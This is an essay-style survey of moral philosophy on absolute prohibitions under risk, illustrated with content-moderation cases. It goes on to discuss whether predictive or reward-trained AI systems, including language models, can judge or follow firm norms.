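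The philosopher Christopher Howard thinks this approach also gives the wrong reason why an act is wrong. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If killing him is wrong because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you aren't a killer, then your reason seems to be about keeping yourself innocent, when it ought to be about him. The consequentializer can answer that you owe him respect, that respect requires you to prefer not to use him as a means, and that this preference makes killing him wrong. The explanation is then about the victim again. But it now relies mostly on respect, and a Kantian may wonder why respect can't make the killing wrong directly, without a preference between outcomes.

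## Whether absolute prohibitions can cope with uncertainty

An absolute prohibition is easy to write into a ranking when the agent knows which options would breach it, because those options can all go at the bottom. But people often don't know which options those are. Suppose it is wrong to suspend an innocent person's account, however much good the suspension would do. Moderators never have proof of guilt, only evidence that makes innocence more or less unlikely, so they need to know how big a risk of suspending an innocent person they may take. The same question arises for other prohibitions. A man who must always keep his promises may have forgotten one, and driving to the shops always carries some chance of killing someone.

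A moderator who is unsure whether someone is innocent can't use a prohibition on suspending innocent people as advice. A believer in the prohibition could still say that she broke it if she suspended an innocent person on excellent evidence, and this may correctly describe what happened. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, distinguishes three policies for cases like hers: refuse to suspend anyone who has any chance of being innocent, refuse only when innocence is certain, or refuse when the chance of innocence is above some threshold. Refusing only when innocence is certain is nearly useless, because it protects nobody whom she has the slightest reason to suspect.

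### When any risk is too much

One way to fit absolute prohibitions into decision theory is to give a breach infinite disvalue. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates the problem with a doctor who has three medicines for a patient who will die without treatment. All three would cure the disease, but the chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent with the first, 1 per cent with the second and one in a hundred million with the third. The doctor should clearly choose the third. But if killing the patient counts as an infinite loss, all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Expected value therefore gives the doctor no reason to prefer the third medicine.

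The problem gets worse if fulfilling a duty has infinite positive value, as in a model Tarsney discusses in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Almost any action has some chance of keeping a forgotten promise and some chance of breaking one, and the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined.

Strict priority, which philosophers call lexical priority, avoids the infinities. An agent who follows it compares options by their risk of a breach and considers other benefits only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Under this rule, the doctor should use the third medicine. But suppose a driver is taking food to a town where a thousand people are starving. The quick route has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a child, and the slow route has no such risk but will get him there too late. Under strict priority,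 he must take the slow route. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a rule of this kind can give consistent advice, but he accepts that it puts any prospect of doing right, however slight, ahead of any prospect of doing good.

A very large finite penalty isn't much better. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, imagines a prohibition that you shouldn't break even to save a million lives. Suppose you can save ten thousand lives with an act that is probably fine, but a few morally sensitive people think it is forbidden, and you give them a 1 per cent chance of being right. One per cent of a penalty bigger than a million lives is bigger than ten thousand lives, so you would have to let the ten thousand die.

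Absolutists can't avoid the problem of uncertainty by forbidding only intentional harm, as some hope to do. People can usually be sure of what they intend, but a moderator can be sure that she intends to suspend someone and still be unsure whether that person is innocent. Huemer makes the same point about a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could claim that he didn't specifically intend to kill innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone below had been a soldier. Anyone who believes in the prohibition would reject that excuse on the grounds that he had good reason to think the people were innocent, and would then have to say how strong such a reason must be for the prohibition to apply.

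### The threshold and the two skiers

The natural repair is to allow small risks and forbid large ones. Suppose the platform may suspend an account when the chance that its holder is innocent is at most 5 per cent. The holders of two unconnected accounts each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so each suspension is permissible on its own. But the chance that both holders are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent, which leaves a 7.84 per cent chance that at least one is innocent. If the threshold also applies to the pair, the platform may suspend either account but not both.

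Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pressed this objection with another case. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. Your moral theory says that you ought to kill people who are deliberately attacking others, but must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. You can't tell whether either skier knows what he is doing, and for each of them the chance of innocence is just below your threshold. You therefore ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so you ought not to shoot both.

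You might reply that these are two decisions and that the threshold applies to each separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose you are a good enough shot to kill both skiers with a single bullet. That looks like one decision with a forbidden level of risk, and it would be strange if you could avoid wrongdoing by using two bullets instead of one.

Huemer calls the principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where doing one act makes the other inappropriate. For example, someone defusing a bomb might be able to cut either the red wire or the blue wire safely, but set off the bomb by cutting both. This isn't a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is safe only if she leaves the blue one alone. The two suspensions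 don't affect each other in this way.

An absolutist could still insist that earlier risks use up an allowance. On this view, suspending the second account is wrong once the platform has suspended the first. Huemer applies this view to criminal trials. If courts convicted only people with a 0.1 per cent chance of innocence, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5 per cent at the fifty-second conviction, and the courts would have to stop. If each jury had a separate allowance, a jury that had already convicted somebody with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure in its next case, while a new jury needed only 95 per cent. A defendant's protection would then depend on his jurors' earlier verdicts.

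The difficulty also arises when some goods are given absolute priority over others. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser benefits could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor who could spend $20,000 on helping the poor or give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which great art takes priority, so either gift alone would be a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But if the donor funds both artists, the combined chance of a masterpiece passes the threshold, and the two gifts together outweigh any amount of help for the poor.

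Lee-Stronach adds a simpler objection to fixed thresholds. Suppose the platform has to suspend one of two accounts. The first holder has a 10 per cent chance of being innocent, and the second has a 40 per cent chance. A 5 per cent threshold forbids both suspensions and gives no reason to prefer the first, although suspending the first holder is less likely to wrong someone. A theory that recommends the safer suspension has to compare the options, which a threshold alone doesn't do.

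### A limit on the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should limit the risk to each person. Each account holder can object to a 4 per cent risk of undeserved suspension. Neither faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, so neither can object to it, and the platform may suspend both. You may also shoot both skiers, whether with one bullet or two. The reply works for prohibitions based on what individuals are entitled to object to, which covers many of the rights Nozick had in mind. It also explains how a court system can be permissible even though it will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

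The threshold takes no account of how many people a decision will wrong. If a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, each with a 4 per cent chance of belonging to an innocent person, it will suspend about 400 innocent people, yet the threshold applies in the same way as if it had suspended only two accounts. To develop the point, Huemer assumes a threshold of 10 per cent and imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it took.

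| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | No |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

A soldier whose only options were to shoot the brother or destroy a city would have to destroy the city. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a similar example about a man who wants to drive to a shop for running shoes. Starting his car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person, who could be anyone on earth. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, smaller than the risk that ordinary driving imposes on a passenger, but he obviously mustn't start the car.

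Aboodi and colleagues could add a separate rule against causing too many deaths in total. That would deal with the city case, but they would have to specify how many deaths are too many and how likely those deaths must be for the rule to apply. The problem of combining risks could then return.

### Where a threshold could come from

Even for a single act, it is hard to see why the threshold should be 5 per cent, or why a tiny increase in risk should make a permissible suspension forbidden. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that is hard to reject. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but vaguely remembers promising to spend the afternoon helping his friend Petunia paint her house. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than either, and breaking one is worse than any other outcome. Suppose there is a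 50 per cent chance that he promised.

| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised (5) | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game without having promised (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

At every level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to be worth that much, and at some levels it is more likely. Economists say that painting stochastically dominates the game, and this makes choosing the game hard to justify. If the chance that he promised falls to 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49 per cent chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore exactly 50 per cent, and finding it doesn't require choosing a number in advance or multiplying by infinity.

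A 50 per cent threshold is far too permissive for serious wrongs. A judge shouldn't punish someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney answers that avoiding dominated options is a minimum requirement, and that absolutists can add stricter ones. He also concedes that if the acceptable risk depends on both the probability of a wrong and its seriousness, the theory moves closer to maximising expected value and loses much of what made it distinctive.

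For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes that an absolutist should assess each choice separately, even if one movement carries out both. If you could shoot either skier and spare the other, you make two choices, whether you use one bullet or two. If you can only shoot both with one bullet or spare both, you make a single choice, and its combined risk is too high. So you may shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks any absolutist who tolerates some risk will have to draw an equally odd line somewhere.

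His argument for this starts with someone who may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If she may do that, a thousand people may each do it for different groups. One person may then take the same thousand risks over her lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing one button that carries out all thousand choices. Now suppose she can only press the button or leave it alone. If she presses it, she expects to kill about ten innocent people and save ten thousand. If that is permissible, it is hard to forbid pressing the button when exactly ten innocent people will certainly die, or when she knows their names. But absolutists deny that she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks they should reject the step where the thousand choices become one. Each of the other steps looks at least as hard to reject, so this is a serious argument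 against absolutism, although it has little force against someone who forbids the first 1 per cent risk and accepts the consequences.

### Expected values for duties

Seth Lazar prefers to weight duties and combine the weights with probabilities. His *In Dubious Battle* considers thresholds for killing under uncertainty, rejects them, and defends a broader decision-theoretic framework. Huemer recommends much the same treatment of risk. If you have a reason of weight W against an act that is certain to breach a duty, you have a reason of weight p × W against an act that has probability p of breaching it.

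Suppose suspending an innocent person counts as a loss of 100, and suspending an abuser as a gain of 5. At a 4 per cent chance of innocence, a suspension has an expected value of 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8. Two such suspensions have a combined expected value of 1.6, so the calculation supports suspending both people as well as suspending each. The highest acceptable chance of innocence is 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. Like the bank's cut-off for card payments, this threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If stopping the abuse is worth 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent.

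Lazar's duties need not be ordinary consequentialist ones, since a person can give more weight to not killing anyone herself than to preventing someone else from killing. In another paper, Lazar argues that the probabilities that matter are the agent's own, provided they are sincere and sane. According to Tenenbaum, Lazar treats favourable expected utility as sufficient but not necessary for an act to be permissible, so agents may still have some freedom to do less than the best. But the prohibition is no longer absolute, because a moderator could suspend someone they knew was innocent if the benefit were more than 100. Huemer is content with this, and doubts that any evidence supports absolute prohibitions over very strong ones. Tarsney thinks that it gives up most of the point of deontology.

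In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) try to keep both absolutism and orthodox expected utility theory. In their example, you should save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. As Martin Smith explains their method, each further headache adds less disvalue than the one before, so the total approaches a limit. If a death is at least as bad as that limit, no number of headaches can outweigh it.

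Suppose a death has a badness of 100, and the total badness of headaches stays below 1 however many there are. A 2 per cent risk of death then counts as 2, which is worse than any number of headaches. A 0.9 per cent risk counts as 0.9, which enough headaches could outweigh. The model forbids preventing headaches by an act that is certain to cause a death, but it allows small risks of death for large enough benefits. The threshold of 1 per cent follows from the values assigned to deaths and headaches.

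The method's drawback appears when more people are ill. Suppose a large group's headaches count as 0.95 in total, and two such groups' headaches count as 0.9975. If there is only one group, curing it is worth a 0.9 per cent risk of killing someone, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. If there is also a second group that nobody can help, curing the first reduces the total only from 0.9975 to 0.95, a gain of 0.0475, so the same risk becomes unacceptable even though the first group is just as ill as before. Martin Smith objects that the method places different values on different people's well-being, which fairly describes this case.

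Lee-Stronach's defence is that the value of doing good can depend on whether you do wrong in the process. He thinks there would be little or no moral value in producing a society's happiness if it required torturing a child. This is easier to believe when the wrong is certain than when a doctor takes a 0.9 per cent risk. To support Nozick's side constraints, the method would also have to limit the value of saving lives, as well as of curing headaches, so that rescuing a billion people counted for less than refraining from one murder.

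### Risk as a change in the act

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to multiply a wrong by its probability. Expected value makes sense for someone who is trying to maximise something. But a person who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to maximise truthfulness, so it is unclear what 30 per cent of a lie would measure. He holds that prohibitions apply to intentional acts, and that what you know affects which acts are open to you.

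Suppose, for example, that you must serve vegetarian food to vegetarian guests, and you don't know whether your guest is one. You should ask her rather than estimate a probability from the fact that she grew up in Texas. If you can't find out, through no fault of your own, you can no longer intentionally serve her a suitable meal, though you may have other duties, such as trying to serve one. Likewise, a rule that permits killing only deliberate attackers permits you to shoot someone if you know that they are attacking deliberately. Otherwise, the prohibition on killing applies.

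Under the separate rules that Tenenbaum suggests for danger, people may not endanger someone's life except for a very significant good, but may impose trivial risks for small goods. He denies that endangerment and trivial risk are just ranges of probability. He is such a bad shot that firing at a man from ten metres away might be less likely to kill the man than driving him home, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him. The stakes can also affect what a person knows. You might know that your llama won't spit on a child if the spit would only upset her, but hesitate to say you know it once you hear that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life.

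A critic will suspect that this account still relies on probability and seriousness and only renames them. Tenenbaum replies that they can matter because they make an act one of endangering someone, and that the act is wrong because it is of that kind. This is coherent, but it helps less in unfamiliar cases. Nobody is likely to dispute that shooting at people is dangerous, but a platform's staff could argue at length about whether a 4 per cent chance of a wrongful suspension "endangers" a user.

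Combining acts is also a problem for appeals to knowledge. A soldier may know, each time he shoots, that his target is an enemy combatant, and still expect to kill a civilian by mistake if the war goes on long enough. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even when each would be permissible alone. He imagines a man who sometimes brings his dog to an office where an unknown colleague has an allergy. She would be in danger only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog, so the occasional visit is fine. The man then becomes the lift operator and rides with the dog all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but his colleague could rightly complain that an accident was bound to happen sooner or later.

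Someone who adds expected values can't easily agree with both verdicts. If the benefit of each trip outweighs its risk, the benefits of a thousand similar trips outweigh their combined risks too, so either the first trip was already wrong or the daily trips are permissible. Tenenbaum rejects Huemer's principle about two rights for this reason, and the lift example supports him better than the skier example does. But he has no clear answer to when acts form a series. His view is also strict in emergencies. If there is a 4 per cent chance that a skier is innocent, you probably don't know that he is an attacker, so on Tenenbaum's view you must let the ten people die.

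### Whether permissibility needs expected values

Later writers have tried to rescue strict priority by letting agents ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach proposed this in *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2018), and Martin Smith develops it. The driver with the food could then take the quick route, because a one-in-a-billion risk is negligible. But someone who ignores enough negligible risks will eventually have taken a large one. Smith suggests judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. On a natural reading, this would make the platform more careful. If 4 per cent of flagged accounts belong to innocent people, the next one is unlikely to belong to an innocent person, but nothing abnormal would have to happen for it to do so.

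Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a problem for all these proposals. If some benefit can justify a small risk of a breach, it seems that a larger benefit should justify a larger risk, and so on until a large enough benefit justifies a breach that is certain to happen. Lazar and Lee-Stronach stop this progression by limiting how large the benefits can get. A threshold stops it at a chosen or derived probability, and Tenenbaum says that at some point the agent is doing a different kind of thing.

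A list of forbidden acts is therefore not a complete theory of permissibility, because it also needs a rule for uncertain cases. That rule need not be to maximise expected value, since strict priority and Tenenbaum's knowledge rule also cover these cases. The argument for expected value is strongest for someone who wants the acceptable risk to rise with the benefit, fall with the seriousness of the wrong, and depend on how many people the act could affect. A moderator who believes that innocent people have a right to their accounts can still use a weight of 100 to decide how careful to be. But she has to accept that a large enough benefit would justify knowingly violating those rights, unless she holds that the benefits of suspension can never add up to 100, however many people they reach.

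## Whether predicting or optimising systems can judge

If a moderator gives each wrongful suspension a weight of 100, a program could do the arithmetic and produce the same verdicts as she does. Some lawyers and philosophers think the program still wouldn't be judging. Some of their arguments concern systems that predict what a competent person would decide, and others concern systems that maximise a score. The dispute about prediction began long before anyone proposed automating a court.

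### Law as a forecast

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Holmes wrote that people pay lawyers to find out when the courts are likely to use the power of the state against them. He recommended looking at law from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail. Such a man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts will do, and Holmes meant nothing more by "the law" than "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a person who does or fails to do something will suffer for it. A lawyer describing a case leaves out the white hat his client wore when making a contract because the hat would not affect what the court does.

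The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he pointed out that a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and has no chance of being caught. This would be a contradiction if having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience. Hart's main objection was that a person's breach of a rule is the court's reason for punishing him, as well as a ground for expecting the court to do so.

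In another chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart added that the predictive theory can at best describe what private people and their advisers say about the law. Suppose a judge on the highest court asks whether the law lets a platform suspend people without a hearing. If the law is whatever she will decide, she can't use it to reach her decision, because she would have to know the decision first. In *On Hart's Ways*, Finnis (2007) quotes Hart's view that when a judge says a rule is valid, the statement is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

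Hart compared the judge to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but he still has to apply the scoring rule, just as the players did before they had a scorer. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the players could only predict his rulings, and he could never be wrong. If "abuse" on a platform meant whatever the reviewers flagged, its rule would work the same way, and anyone else could apply it only by predicting what the reviewers would flag.

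Holmes's view is less vulnerable to this objection than it seems, because he was describing what lawyers do for clients. In the same essay he complained that judges neglected their duty to weigh social advantage, so he was not advising them to forecast their own rulings. Hart accepted that when a rule's meaning is unsettled, a guarded prediction is often all that a lawyer can usefully offer. But he thought that such predictions mostly rely on courts treating rules as standards to follow. Similarly, we can predict that a chess player will move her bishop diagonally because she accepts the rules of chess.

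### The syntax monster

Machine learning has revived the question, because a program might learn to predict rulings accurately. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every word of a human judge's ruling from statistical patterns in other texts, and never makes a mistake. A Martian does the same from the positions of physical particles. People let these creatures replace their judges. If the monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, it can only answer that certain patterns of characters appeared with certain frequencies in other texts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, as he could if a human judge's only reason was that she had missed lunch. Both explanations might be accurate, but neither is an attempt to justify the ruling.

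This objection doesn't apply to all prediction. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist's reports rely on correlations anyway. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks we also expect a rationale from courts, meaning a legal or moral reason on which the judge bases her decision. The reason needn't be a good one. Even a judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule has a rationale, because she can say that the rule requires her decision.

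One could reply that the monster does give reasons, since it reproduces the whole ruling. The American law professor Eugene Volokh similarly argues that we should accept AI judges if they write persuasive opinions, however they reach their results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that the reasons in the monster's opinion played no part in its decision, so they are no better than reasons a bystander thinks of afterwards. He adds that in many cases no outcome is right in advance, and that a ruling in those cases is right partly because it came from a process that decides on the basis of reasons. This is more convincing for hard cases than for easy ones, because if a statute plainly requires Tom to pay, he has a reason to pay whoever points it out.

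Juries pose a bigger problem, because they give no reasons for their verdicts and jurors may have different reasons for the same verdict. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful. He suggests that juries decide only questions of fact, or that each juror has a rationale even if the jury doesn't state one, but he isn't sure that either answer works. If neither does, his argument may apply only to trials without juries.

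The weakest step is the one from the monster to actual machines. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates how the monster decides, then assumes that all data-driven AI, present and future, also decides by correlation, by predicting what people would regard as correct. One of his examples is a program that flags hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues, whom he cites, found that people are less likely to say a post breaks a rule against hate speech than to say it contains hate speech. A program trained on the first kind of answer therefore matches human moderators better.

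A program trained to predict answers may decide in some other way. A child rewarded for matching the answers at the back of a book may learn to add, and then get new sums right without predicting what the book would say. We can't tell from the training method alone whether a trained network applies a rule or relies on surface patterns, because that depends on what happens inside it.

Hart's remarks about hunches suggest a way to investigate whether a system judges. A chess player and a baby may push the same piece to the same square. The player is following the rules even if she never thought about them, because she would cite them if challenged and would criticise a move that broke them. Hart accepted that a judge could decide by hunch and pick a rule afterwards to make the decision look justified, but he thought we could often tell when this had happened.

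Suppose a program suspends somebody and cites a rule against repeated unwelcome contact. Investigators could rewrite the file so that the contact was welcome, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict depends on the user's spelling instead, the program didn't decide by the rule it cited. A program that passed many such tests might still lack what Hart called the internal point of view, that of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to her own conduct. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low bar requires only that a rule be among the decision's grounds.

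### Forecasting one's own decision

Hart's judge cannot learn the law by predicting herself. Some decision theorists hold, more generally, that people can't predict their own choices while they are still deliberating. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi argued that someone who is still deciding can be certain that she will choose one of her options, but not which one. If a moderator were certain that she would suspend an account, asking for verification would no longer be a serious possibility for her, and she would have nothing left to decide. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also defended the stronger claim that someone who is still deciding can't even assign probabilities to choosing each option.

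Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* reports two arguments for the stronger claim. One assumes that a person's probabilities are tied to the bets she would accept. Suppose the moderator values suspension at 7 and verification at 5.2, and somebody offers her bets that she will ask for verification.

| If she asks for verification | If she doesn't | Value of betting and asking | What she does |
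|---|---|---|---|
| She wins 3 | She loses 10 | 8.2 | Takes the bet and asks |
| She wins 1 | She loses 0.1 | 6.2 | Refuses the bet and suspends |

Taking the first bet suggests she thinks there is at least a 77 per cent chance that she will ask, while refusing the second suggests she thinks the chance is at most 9 per cent. Both choices are sensible, because she can make sure she wins any bet she takes. Her bets therefore reflect what she stands to gain, and we can't infer a probability from them. The second argument is that such probabilities would not help her choose, because the value of suspending the account depends on whether the holder is abusive, not on how likely the moderator is to suspend it.

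In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects these arguments and several others, and suggests many uses for such probabilities. The argument from betting seems to prove too little. A homeowner who could win a fortune by betting that his house will burn down might be tempted to set fire to it. His bets would be a poor guide to how likely he thinks a fire is, but he can still have an opinion about that. The probabilities can also be useful. A moderator who knows that she suspends almost everyone late on Friday afternoons has good evidence about what she will do with a file she opens then, and a good reason to leave it until Monday.

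Hart and Stuart Hampshire wrote about a similar distinction in 1958. They held that a person who intends to do something knows what she will do from her reasons for doing it, not from observing herself. Finnis thinks they were right about this knowledge but confused it with a prediction.

Even Levi's stronger claim doesn't apply to other people's forecasts. A program may predict the moderator's decision perfectly while she is still deliberating. A problem arises if she uses the prediction to decide. Suppose a platform shows its reviewers forecasts of their own verdicts, and the tired reviewers always adopt them. Whether the program forecast "suspend" or "reinstate" for an account, the forecast would come true. The program would have a perfect record even though nobody had judged the account.

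### Matching a judgment and justifying an act

A forecast can match a judgment without justifying an act. Hart's and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's arguments are compatible with perfect matching, so better accuracy doesn't answer them. But a forecast can provide some justification, because it can be evidence. Suppose reviewers who study a file are right about whether the holder is abusive 90 per cent of the time, and a program predicts their verdicts correctly 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. The predicted verdict is right when the reviewer and the program are both right, or when their errors cancel out:

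0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

An 86 per cent chance of being right might justify a temporary suspension in an emergency. But suppose the reviewers had been following an office ritual that had nothing to do with abuse and was right only half the time. The program could still predict their verdicts 95 per cent of the time, but the predicted verdicts would be right only half the time. The forecast therefore supports the suspension only if the reviewers had good reasons for their verdicts, or if something else connects those verdicts with the truth. A platform can act on forecasts, but it has to be able to explain why the predicted verdicts deserve to be followed.

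### Options with no best

A system that maximises a score doesn't have to predict anybody's verdict, but it does have to put the options on a single scale, and some may not fit on one. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains this with Chang's example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely by taste. You have tried both, and neither tastes better overall. If they were equally good, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it better than the sorbet, but you may find that it doesn't. Ignorance can't explain this, since you know how everything tastes. Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice like this one, a person can create a new reason by committing to one option.

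No single set of scores fits these judgments, because the sorbet would have to score the same as both the plain pie and the better pie, which must score higher than the plain one. Goodman concludes that machines cannot settle such choices, since machine learning needs an objective that gives every result a number. He also doubts a program can learn people's values by watching them choose, because someone who picks pie over sorbet doesn't necessarily think the pie is at least as good. His main example is a firm that wants its hiring program to be fair. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. He thinks that some are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

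The argument is effective against a program that insists on one score for each option. But a program can keep several scores:

| Way of scoring taste | Plain pie | Pie with cream | Sorbet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness counts more | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Freshness counts more | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the program ranks one option above another only when it scores higher on both rows, pie with cream is better than plain pie, and the sorbet is neither better nor worse than either pie, which matches your judgments. No dessert is at least as good as all the others, but nothing is better than the sorbet or the pie with cream, so the program can rule out the plain pie and treat the other two as permissible. A follower of Chang may say that parity is a distinct relation, not a disagreement between two scales, but the program still rules out the right options.

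It is harder to say whether a program could commit itself. It could pick the sorbet at random, record the choice, and favour fresh desserts from then on. That may be no more than tossing a coin and remembering the result, but Goodman doesn't say precisely what a human commitment adds. His claim that it would be unconscionable to let AI choose what fairness means is more convincing as a claim about what people are owed. Job applicants may be owed a choice by somebody who can answer for it, even if a program could choose just as well. The conflict between definitions of fairness doesn't prove that they are on a par, because one might be better even if not everyone has recognised it.

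### Whether reward can produce a firm limit

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes a broader claim, that systems trained by reward can't be governed by norms at all. The paper is mainly about language models that developers train with human feedback. The developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text. People then rank its answers, and a second model learns from their rankings to give any answer a single score. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Sarma's argument can be set out in five steps:

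1. A system is governed by norms only if it refuses to trade certain limits for other goods, and can stop when a limit is threatened, whatever it would gain by continuing.
2. Training by reward combines everything that matters into one number.
3. A system trained in this way maximises that number in everything it does.
4. A system that maximises one number will cross any limit for a large enough gain, and will stop only if stopping scores highest.
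5. Therefore, no such system is governed by norms.

Sarma illustrates the fourth step with a system that gets 100 points for accuracy and 10 for satisfying the user. It will sacrifice accuracy whenever doing so earns 101 points of satisfaction. But if satisfaction can never earn more than 10 points, it will never make that trade. A ranking can also place every forbidden outcome below every allowed one, so that no gain is large enough to make the system choose a forbidden outcome while it can still refrain. Sarma replies that even an infinite penalty is unstable and still belongs to the logic of maximising. Such a penalty is unstable when the system is unsure which acts are forbidden, as the doctor with three medicines was. But it doesn't follow that every maximiser would do something forbidden for a large enough gain.

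The third step is more important. Developers use the reward to adjust a model during training, and nothing normally calculates a reward when the finished model answers a user. Sarma writes that the finished model always produces the highest-scoring text by "argmax", which means picking whatever has the highest value. But a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and picking the most probable piece is different from working out which answer would earn the most reward.

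Training on a single score needn't produce a maximiser. Suppose a program has one adjustable setting, the probability that it suspends someone without a hearing. In training it loses a point for every such suspension, and the training method lowers the setting until it reaches zero. Someone then offers the program a million points to suspend one person without a hearing. The probability stays at zero, because the program has no way of taking the offer into account. The program doesn't understand norms, so it doesn't disprove Sarma's conclusion, but it does show that the third step doesn't follow from the second.

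Sarma uses a similar point to explain why people can follow norms. Natural selection favoured fitness, but it produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", whose mechanisms work by their own logic, so an executive pursuing money can stop when the next step would be wrong. If selection for a single quantity can produce such a mechanism, training for a single quantity might too. Sarma replies that an objective determines every internal step of an AI system, whereas selection doesn't determine every step of a brain. This reply assumes what the third step was supposed to establish.

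Sarma argues that the alarm that makes a system stop can't depend on reasoning, because a system whose reasoning has failed can't trust it to detect the failure, and a second system to monitor the first would need a third to monitor it. The alarm must work more like the pain that makes someone pull their hand off a hot stove, or like a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when its software hangs. Yet Sarma also holds that norms are too sensitive to context for any list of rules to capture. One of these norms is not to assert anything without enough evidence, and it is hard to see how a reflex could detect that a legal brief breaks it by citing cases that don't exist. If people detect this by trained perception, a trained network might do so in the same way.

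Sarma rejects the solution of adding a filter that blocks forbidden outputs, because a filter controls the optimiser from outside without giving it norms of its own. That distinction is reasonable if the question is whether the machine is an agent, but people who live near a power station may care only whether the limit holds. Sarma leaves open whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components could count as norm-governed, calling this an empirical question about particular designs.

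### Tasks that a reward cannot express

A narrower worry about rewards has better mathematical support. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that is given at each step and depends only on the current situation and action. These include some tasks that only divide ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

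Rewards assigned separately to each decision can't fully express the rule that a platform must treat like cases alike. Suppose a program reviews two equally abusive accounts in turn. It may suspend both or spare both, but not suspend only one. Say it earns *a* for suspending the first account and *b* for sparing it, and *c* for suspending the second and *d* for sparing it. For the rewards to pick out exactly the acceptable patterns, *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* must both be greater than *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. But the two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be greater.

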